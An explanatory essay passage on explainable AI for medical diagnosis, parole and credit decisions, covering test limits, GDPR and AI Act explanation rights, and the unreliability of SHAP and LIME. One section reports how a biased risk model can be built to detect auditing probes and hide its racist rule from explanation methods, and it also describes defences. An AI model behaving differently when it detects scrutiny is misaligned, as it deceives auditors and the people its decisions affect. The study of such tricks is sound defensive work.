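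The hard cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that a patient doesn't have. Suppose a disease affects one emergency patient in 1,000, and a system detects it in 80% of those who have it but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, it would catch eight of the ten who are ill and send about 100 others for tests they don't need. Testing the system only on ill patients could measure its 80% detection rate but not its 1% false alarm rate.

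A test score also applies only to the version of the system that was tested, and developers can easily swap in a newer model. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from better underlying models. A newer model may also have been trained on the published cases, which would inflate its score on them.

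Some of these gaps are closing. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that included real emergency cases. At the triage stage, OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. The lead was much smaller than in Microsoft's simulations, although the tasks differed. The model worked from text alone, and the patients had already been treated. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and doctors assess them independently. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* want realistic tests of this kind before hospitals deploy such systems.

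### What an average leaves out

Cinà and colleagues agree that hospitals must test their models, but see no reason to choose between testing and explanation. One of their concerns is the individual patient, for whom an average can be misleading. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) reports that its system, MIRA, was right in 88.9% of 574 cases covering eight diseases, but in 98.6% of appendicitis cases and 72.4% of pneumonia cases. These figures depend on the diagnosis recorded at discharge, which can itself be wrong.

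Testers can report each disease separately, as this study did, but they soon run out of cases. With eight diseases, there are about 72 cases of each, and dividing those by sex and three age groups leaves about 12 per group. No test could measure how accurate the system is for a woman of 80 with pneumonia and kidney disease.

An explanation would help a patient only if it let her doctor tell right predictions from wrong ones. For chest X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps added practically nothing beyond the model's confidence. Cinà and colleagues reply that images are a special case because a pixel means nothing by itself. If an explanation of a prediction from medical records names the patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what glucose does and can check the entry. This seems likely to help doctors catch wrong entries and absurd reasons. It is less clear that it would help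 them catch a wrong prediction when the reasons look sensible, and only trials with doctors can settle that.

Their other concern is that a model can become less reliable when its input data change. A pill contains the same drug in every hospital, but X-ray images vary with the scanner, and the pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained did much worse at a third hospital. Clinical trials also have this weakness, because their participants often differ from ordinary patients and their results can quickly go out of date.

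London's answer is to keep checking the model's accuracy, which works but takes time. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% after a hospital changes its equipment. With 100 confirmed diagnoses, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about three points, so staff could easily miss the fall. With 400, chance typically moves it by about 1.5 points and the fall stands out, but a hospital that confirms 20 diagnoses a week would need 20 weeks to collect that many.

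By then the staff would know that something had gone wrong, but not what. They could retrain the model on local cases without finding the cause, but if a scanner is storing images in reverse, it would be quicker to fix the scanner. Cinà and colleagues also say that developers discard the vast majority of models before any trial because explanations show they are clinically implausible. They give no figures, but if this is even partly true, explanations save a lot of money and keep some bad models away from patients. That is consistent with London's argument, since a developer can use explanations to decide what to test and still rely on the test.

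Cinà and colleagues also object to the comparison with drugs. They think AI is more like an X-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate because they have to recognise when it is failing. That is a good reason to teach doctors when a model fails. But testing can reveal many of the conditions in which it fails, and explaining each prediction may not be necessary.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the whole debate, finds the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend them to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

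### Prisoners whose outcomes nobody sees

All of this assumes that testers can find out whether the model was right. They could for Microsoft's cases because every published case came with a final diagnosis. But a parole board can find out whether a prisoner would offend again only by releasing him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a board follows a risk score for 1,000 prisoners, releasing 600 and refusing 400. Within two years, police rearrest 120 of the 600. The board knows that it was right about the other 480 people it released, or 80%. It doesn't know how many of the 400 it refused would have been rearrested if released. The table shows two possibilities that fit its records equally well.

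| | If the score works | If the score is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and arrested again | 120 of 600 | 120 of 600 |
| Refused, and would have been arrested again | 280 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| Refused, and would not have been | 120 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Correct decisions overall | 76% | 56% |

In the right-hand column, the prisoners the board refused were no more dangerous than the ones it released. A lottery would have chosen equally well, and the board would have made more correct decisions (80%) by releasing everyone. But the board's records contain only the top row, which is the same in both columns, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. Ingram and colleagues' accuracy figures for Georgia have the same limit, because their data cover only people released on parole.

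Some parole boards are more lenient than others, and the people they release give a partial indication of how similar prisoners refused elsewhere might have behaved, if the two groups really are similar. Most refused prisoners are also released eventually, but by then they are older and may have completed training, so their behaviour doesn't show how they would have behaved if released earlier.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. If the board released 40 of the 400 at random, it would expect about 28 new arrests if the score works and about eight if it is useless, a difference too large to miss. But the board would have to release people it considers dangerous, and if the score works, some of those 28 arrests would be for crimes against people who, unlike patients in a drug trial, never agreed to the risk.

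Medicine has a milder form of the same problem. Patients whom a model judges healthy are less likely to have a biopsy that could show the model was wrong. But doctors can call some of them back for a scan, and many who are ill will return when they get worse. Someone wrongly refused parole has no similar way to show the mistake, since good behaviour in prison doesn't prove that he would have behaved well outside.

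London's argument depends on testing being more reliable than theory. In parole, theories about why people reoffend are weak, but tests that cover only released prisoners also miss a large share of the possible errors. By London's standard, a score tested only on those prisoners is not yet validated for refusing parole. A readable score would have the same gap in its data.

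## The case that people are owed reasons, and the laws that say so

A prisoner who stays in prison because of a risk score may have a complaint even if the score is accurate. Kate Vredenburgh explains why in *The Right to Explanation*.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent your interests and values to others and to advance them within an institution. This interest is strongest where other people hold power over you and you can't leave, as with a prisoner who can't choose a different parole board.

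Reasons help people seek recourse and contest decisions, which serves their interest in self-advocacy. Vredenburgh considers this interest important enough to place a duty on institutions to give reasons, as long as the duty isn't too burdensome.

The duty covers two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation identifies the rules and the facts about the person that led to the decision. A normative explanation justifies those rules. If a scorecard counts youth against a prisoner, the causal explanation is that his age raised his score, and the normative explanation is why his age should count against him. SHAP scores and counterfactuals can provide the causal explanation at best. The parole board has to provide the normative one, and it can hardly justify a rule that nobody has been able to find in the model.

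The main objection is that giving people reasons protects them only weakly and may harm others. An auditor with access to the model and thousands of cases can find bias that no prisoner could find from his own letter, as Wachter and colleagues accept. And if a parole board has to use a less accurate model in order to give reasons, other prisoners are harmed. Suppose a readable model wrongly keeps 30 more people per thousand in prison than a black box would. Unless the reasons help at least 30 people per thousand to overturn a wrong refusal, more people will be wrongly kept in prison than under the black box.

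An auditor looking at thousands of cases is unlikely to notice that a clerk typed one man's age as 22 instead of 32, but the man would see it at once. He also can't learn from an audit how to use the next year to improve his chances of parole. Audits are weak in parole because boards never learn what the prisoners they refused would have done if released. Using a readable model for parole also often loses little accuracy.

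The objection is stronger in medicine. A patient can rarely correct anything in an X-ray, can often ask for a second opinion, and mostly wants the right diagnosis. Vredenburgh's argument therefore supports a right to reasons more clearly for prisoners than for patients.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The best-known legal version of the right is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only when a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

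According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the idea began with a 1978 French law that barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended the principle to other decisions.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also gives someone subject to such a decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

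Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. They argued that a company could satisfy Article 15 by giving everyone the same general description of its system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

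### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

A bank refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the removal of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

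The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in what the bank does. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that is solely automated and significantly affects the person. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have owed OQ, the loan applicant, an explanation of the score. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have made a decision, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

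It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. SCHUFA therefore needed one of its three exceptions to apply. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided one, since that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The judgment sets no percentage of cases in which a lender must follow a score for the score to play a determining role. A lender that follows it in 995 cases out of 1,000 is clearly covered, but one that departs from it in 200 might not be. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review", as Rijo notes. A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if an official approves every score without looking at the file.

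### What a company has to explain

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court and lost in October 2019, partly because it had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

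Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already explained enough. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what information she should get. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so CK could check whether it had treated her consistently.

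The operator had turned CK down for poor credit, but the information the agency had given her showed that her credit standing was very good, so there was good reason to check.

The CJEU largely ended the academic dispute with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. The court found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in the person's case. The judges reasoned from the law's purpose, since people can't effectively give their point of view or contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. This reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's reply and to the part of Vredenburgh's argument about decisions already made.

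The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them, so the formula on the expert's list would not have met the duty by itself. A model's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

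The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness, so a plausible account of some other procedure would not comply, even if the customer found it clear. This is a problem for a company with a large black-box model, because an explanation short enough for a customer to understand may leave out much of what the model did. The judgment doesn't specify how much a company may leave out. Lawyers from Covington, some of whom had represented Dun & Bradstreet, point out on the blog Inside Privacy that the judgment gives no further detail on how to describe the "procedure and principles".

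As an example, the CJEU said a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the court did not call it that. For CK, it might have shown that she would have passed with a different address. It is disputed whether such technical explanations satisfy the duty in practice.

People also have a separate right, under the opening words of Article 15(1), to see the personal data a company holds about them, whether or not the company makes automated decisions. A company that gives a customer a counterfactual but withholds the data has therefore not met all its obligations. In the earlier parole example, a copy of the data would have shown the mistyped age.

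Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This procedure could also help with the expert's list of other people's scores, since a judge could compare the scores without showing them to CK.

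### Newer rights for borrowers and others

Two later EU laws add rights to an explanation. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) compares them with the GDPR.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision has significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
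| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system has significant adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably 2 December 2027 |

A bank can avoid Article 22 by having an employee seriously review each case, but the credit directive applies even when automation is only part of the assessment. Borrowers can also ask for human intervention, give their point of view and request a review of the decision. Since a directive works through national legislation, borrowers in a country that is late in passing that legislation may not yet be able to use these rights against a private bank.

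Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers the uses of AI listed in Annex III, including hiring and assessing creditworthiness, except those in critical infrastructure. The explanation has to come from the organisation that uses the system, not from its developer. It concerns the decision as a whole and the part AI played in it, so a company might comply without explaining much about the model itself. But Inside Privacy expects courts to take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account when they interpret Article 86.

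The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date for Annex III.

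The start date of Article 86 itself is less certain. The article is in the part of the Act on remedies, not among the duties for high-risk systems, so someone refused a job in early 2027 could argue that it already applies. The employer could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the rules that classify it take effect. The employer's reading seems more likely, but a court may have to decide.

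### Enforcement in Europe

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. It is also the second-largest fine under EU privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. Uber's software had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

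The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022. By October 2026, Uber had stopped the violations and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The authority fined Uber for making decisions without human involvement and for telling drivers too little about them. The fine gives companies a strong reason to add human reviewers and inform people about automated decisions. It offers little guidance on what makes a good explanation, because the authority did not have to judge whether an explanation accurately described a model.

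Enforcement of the right to an explanation itself has been slower and smaller in scale. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the CJEU's judgment. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide proper information. Few people would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract, so regulators and organisations that bring complaints on behalf of many people will probably matter more than individual lawsuits.

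The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its version of the law. Since February 2026, it has permitted significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

### Credit refusals in the United States, and other rules

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. An applicant who doesn't get proper reasons can sue for any losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

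The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to find the reasons for a low score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors where the applicant falls furthest below that average. The choice of average can greatly change which reasons the applicant is given, as a made-up example shows.

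| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Years in job | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Payment record | 5 | 30 | 28 |

Compared with people who barely qualified for the loan, the applicant is furthest behind on her payment record, by 25 points, but compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on income, by 30 points. The lender may use either method, so the same refusal can have two different main reasons. SHAP scores depend on a baseline in the same way. The first comparison is probably more useful to her because it shows where she differs from people who narrowly got the loan.

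The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. A letter can list "length of employment" without adding that it was too short. Such a letter is much less than Vredenburgh asks for, but applicants get it without going to court.

Colorado has tried to go further. In 2024 it passed a broad AI law that would have given people the principal reasons for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. The state is now writing rules for a newer law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and an interim draft appeared on 6 October 2026.

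In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill comments on the draft rules and asks that they require reasons specific to each decision. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. An applicant who learns that the records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve can check the records or dispute what counts as relevant. Thornhill also proposes that reviewers be able to change decisions and that they record what they considered. The state had not adopted these proposals when Thornhill published the comment.

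Under new rules in Canada, banks and insurers had less than a year, as of July 2026, to show regulators how their AI makes decisions, according to Friesen (2026) in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*. A regulator can read a technical report that would mean nothing to a customer, so this duty fits the case for testing better than the case for a personal right to reasons.

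### Prisoners and patients

The strongest of these rights mostly don't apply to parole. The GDPR exempts public authorities when they carry out criminal penalties, and a separate EU directive for police and criminal justice applies instead. That directive prohibits solely automated decisions that harm a person unless a law authorises them and provides for human intervention. But its right of access omits the phrase "the logic involved", on which the CJEU based the right to an explanation. So a prisoner whose parole board follows a score in almost every case can't simply rely on CK's victory.

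Article 86 of the AI Act may help more. Annex III includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will reoffend, and the Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties. This should cover many parole scores, although that may depend on whether a board or a court decides parole in a given country. National law can also restrict the right to an explanation. Even if Article 86 applies, most European prisoners won't be able to use it until December 2027.

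American prisoners have an older and weaker protection. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the Supreme Court held that where state law gave prisoners an expectation of parole, the board had to hear the prisoner and tell him in what respects he fell short, but did not have to identify the evidence it relied on. A board could therefore tell a man that he poses too great a risk without mentioning his risk score, let alone his age. Where parole is entirely at the board's discretion, the Constitution doesn't require even that, though state law may. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, even though the method behind them is secret.

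In medicine, the explanations the law calls for are mostly for doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must let the clinician "independently review the basis" for its advice, so that the clinician doesn't have to rely mainly on it. A program that recommends a drug might qualify if it shows the guideline and the patient data behind the recommendation. A program that gives only a risk score, with no way to see how it was calculated, probably would not.

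If software fails this test, the FDA can regulate it as a device and require evidence that it is safe and effective. In effect, the law lets developers choose between explaining their software's advice and having the FDA check it, which is a compromise between two of the four views. Developers of X-ray classifiers don't have this choice, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, even if it provides a good heat map.

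European patients also have little claim to an explanation of a diagnosis. Article 22 usually doesn't apply when a doctor makes the decision. If doctors almost always followed the software, a patient could try to rely on the SCHUFA judgment, but it's unclear whether it would apply to a diagnosis. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and software that reads X-rays generally falls outside that list because it counts as high-risk as a medical device. The developer will have to give the hospital enough information to interpret the output, but the patient gets no matching right.

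Annex III includes software used to decide how urgently emergency patients need treatment, so a patient whom such a program wrongly gives low priority may be able to demand an explanation under Article 86. That right may not extend to a patient whose X-ray another program misreads.

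## Whether an explanation describes the model accurately

The CJEU requires a company to describe the procedure it "actually applied". Nobody can determine that procedure by inspecting a large black box, so the company and its customer both have to trust an explanation method. Scrambling tests like those for saliency maps can detect a method that ignores the model, but a method that passes may still describe the model wrongly.

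### Different methods, different top features

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly use explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They typically looked at the five to ten features with the highest scores. Most said two methods disagreed if they picked different features, ranked the same features differently, or gave the same feature opposite signs.

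The researchers then measured disagreement on a small neural network with seven inputs, including age, race and number of priors. They had trained it on records of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS would rate someone as high or low risk. They compared six explanation methods in all 15 possible pairs. For 10 of those pairs, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, and stronger still on sentences from news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words.

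Two explanation methods can both be accurate and still rank features differently, because they measure different things. Suppose a risk score is 100, minus the prisoner's age, plus 5 for each prior offence. The prisoner is 24 and has two priors, while the average prisoner is 36 and has one. The score changes by 5 points per prior and 1 point per year of age, so a gradient ranks priors first. SHAP compares him with the average prisoner. His youth adds 12 points and his extra prior adds 5, so SHAP ranks age first. The COMPAS results fit this account. Methods that measure the slope agreed with each other, as did methods that multiply the slope by the feature's value, but the two groups consistently disagreed.

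Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, but users need to know which question each method answers, and few seem to. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

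*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Developers would then have fewer conflicting explanations to choose between, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

### The same decision from different models

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applies the same explanation method, SHAP, to five types of model trained on 24 datasets. Four are built from decision trees and one is a logistic regression. The paper compares the models' SHAP rankings in 93,510 pairs, using only the test cases on which all five made the same prediction, about 68% of the total. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

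On the COMPAS data, XGBoost and the logistic regression both classified some of the same defendants as high-risk. SHAP ranked prior convictions as the main factor in XGBoost's prediction (38%) and age as the main factor in the logistic regression's (42%).

The made-up model with scores of 20, 30, 40 and 70 shows how this can happen. Suppose a second model starts at 10 and adds 30 points for youth and 20 for many priors, so its scores for the same four kinds of prisoner are 10, 40, 30 and 60. With the cut-off at 50, both models label only young men with many priors as high risk, so they make the same decision about everyone. When SHAP compares such a man with an older man with few priors, it attributes 20 points to youth and 30 to priors under the first model, but 30 to youth and 20 to priors under the second.

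The SHAP values are correct for both models, and much of the disagreement that Thackshanaramana found may be of this kind. The study also counted predictions as the same whenever their labels matched, so one model could have been barely above the cut-off and another far above it. The models' average accuracy also varied slightly, from 79.2% to 82.7%.

In a smaller experiment, XGBoost and logistic regression were trained on the same data, and 61.9% of their explanations fell below the 0.5 mark. The paper contrasts this with perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds. But the seed probably makes no difference at XGBoost's default settings, in which case the models compared were identical. Explanations from neural networks of the same type fell below the mark 34.4% of the time, so differences in model type can't be the only cause of disagreement.

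Thackshanaramana suggests training several models and averaging the correlations between their explanations of each case. A further model's explanation agreed 89.2% of the time when the average was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The paper recommends sending cases below 0.5 to a person. A low average is a useful warning for anyone who wants to know what in the defendant's record points to high risk. But the average doesn't measure faithfulness, because an explanation that no other model shares can still be an accurate account of the model that made the decision, which is what the CJEU asks for.

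Explanations of different models can disagree only mildly when the underlying pattern is simple. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a formula that adds and subtracts four features, then trained five types of model on them. SHAP ranked the number of credit inquiries first and the length of credit history second for all five models. Only the last two features, which were almost equally important in the formula, sometimes swapped places. Li emphasises that the SHAP values still differed and argues for giving people a set of explanations instead of one.

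### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

An owner with something to hide can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), using records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County. Their biased model labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.

LIME and SHAP run a model on invented cases that often don't look like real people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of convictions. Slack and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to tell invented cases from real ones. Their disguised model applied the racist rule when a case looked real and used a feature unrelated to race when it looked invented.

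LIME then ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant in the test group. For 84% of them, SHAP no longer ranked race first. The disguised models still made the same decisions as the racist model for all defendants in the LIME test and 91% in the SHAP test. In a sense the explanations were accurate, because they described what the models did with the invented people.

The trick depends on recognising invented cases, so the obvious defence is to invent more realistic ones. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) takes this approach. The title refers to Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. In housing data, for example, careless sampling produces large houses with tiny prices, which a deceptive model can easily detect. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023)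 surveys similar defences, such as sampling from people similar to the one being assessed or letting users rule out impossible combinations of features. However, realistic sampling is hard when many features are correlated, and the trick partly worked against SHAP even when the second classifier was not very accurate.

An auditor with real records can more simply run the disguised model on actual defendants and compare the results by race. The bias is obvious at once, because the model still makes its usual biased decisions on real cases. Measuring outcomes directly is also safer than relying on explanations when nobody has disguised the model. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added training meant to reduce stereotypes in a model that reads European human rights cases. The gaps between groups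 didn't shrink, but the SHAP explanations changed. In all five runs, the words they ranked highest became worse at reproducing the model's prediction on their own. Someone who looked only at the explanations might have thought that the training had affected fairness.

### What feature scores cannot test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem can occur even when owners are honest and sampling is good. Their theorem covers every feature attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

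People often use these scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a prisoner has five prior offences and the model uses nothing else. Because the scores must add up, SHAP has to give priors his score minus the prison average. Here are two models he might be facing:

| Prior offences | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 |

If the models agree on everyone else, and equal numbers of prisoners have four and six priors, the two averages are the same. If that average is 30, SHAP gives his priors +20 under both models. But if a court quashed one of his convictions, his score would fall to 40 under model A and rise to 60 under model B. He can't tell from the +20 which would happen.

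Bilodeau and colleagues show that someone can construct such a pair for any two behaviours near the person's own values, as long as the type of model is flexible enough. Ordinary neural networks are. The trick is to adjust the model further away, where the change alters the baseline but not the behaviour in question. Now suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores which of the two behaviours a model has. Sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed success rate on models with one behaviour, and specificity is its guaranteed success rate on models with the other. The theorem states that

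$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better total than chance. This limit applies to judging whether raising a feature would help or hurt, which matters for recourse, and whether the model responds to the feature at all. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded an eligibility rule had no effect because its Shapley values were near zero. That conclusion may be right, but the values can't guarantee it.

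These guarantees have to hold for every model in the class, including strange ones that no training procedure would produce. The methods might work better on real models, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They compared the scores with how the networks' output changed when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images, where the researchers treated each pixel as a feature. This is stronger evidence against SHAP in practice than the theorem alone, although the networks for tabular data were small and commercial risk scores often use decision trees.

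They propose testing the model directly. A parole board that wants to know how one fewer conviction would change the result can edit the entry and run the model again. Larger questions take more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a steady model responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark, detecting over 90% of the models that do, with no false alarms. The prisoner can run these tests only if someone gives him access to the model.

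*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate feature scores can fail even for very simple functions if just one group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the earlier parole example, a single score for "young with many priors" would avoid splitting the 20-point interaction between age and prior record.

### When an explanation is informative

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns feature scores. Günther and colleagues' definition of an informative explanation also covers anchors and counterfactuals.

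They start with a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, which represents what the person already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. The person then learns the model's output $f(x_0)$ for his own case $x_0$. That leaves the functions that fit the prediction:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}\;:\;g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

Next he receives an explanation. That leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, which contains the functions in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ for which the same explanation would also be correct.

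Almost any explanation excludes some function, so a smaller set is not enough. Günther and colleagues want it to matter for actual predictions. They draw a random sample $S$ of other people and list every combination of outputs that the functions in each set could give them, written $\mathcal{F}|_S$. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it shortens the list:

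$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

Suppose a model uses only age and labels a man of 30 high-risk. He receives the counterfactual explanation that the model would have labeled him low-risk at 40. He wonders how the model labels two other prisoners, aged 25 and 50. The table shows which combinations of labels remain possible for them if the model is a decision tree with at most one split, and which remain possible if the tree can have any number of splits.

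| Labels at 25 and 50 | One split, decision only | One split, with counterfactual | Any number of splits, decision only | Any number of splits, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | possible | ruled out | possible | possible |
| high, low | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| low, high | possible | ruled out | possible | possible |
| low, low | ruled out | ruled out | possible | possible |

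With one split, the counterfactual settles everything. The split must lie between 30 and 40, so everyone younger than 30 is high-risk and everyone over 40 is low-risk. With any number of splits, it settles nothing. The tree could label a sliver of ages around 40 low-risk and do anything elsewhere. (The mathematics treats age as continuous, so the chance of sampling someone aged exactly 40 is zero.)

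The same thing happens with other explanations. These are the main results:

| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions in general, even if their slope is limited | Functions whose slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth, and additive models built from them | Trees of limited depth |
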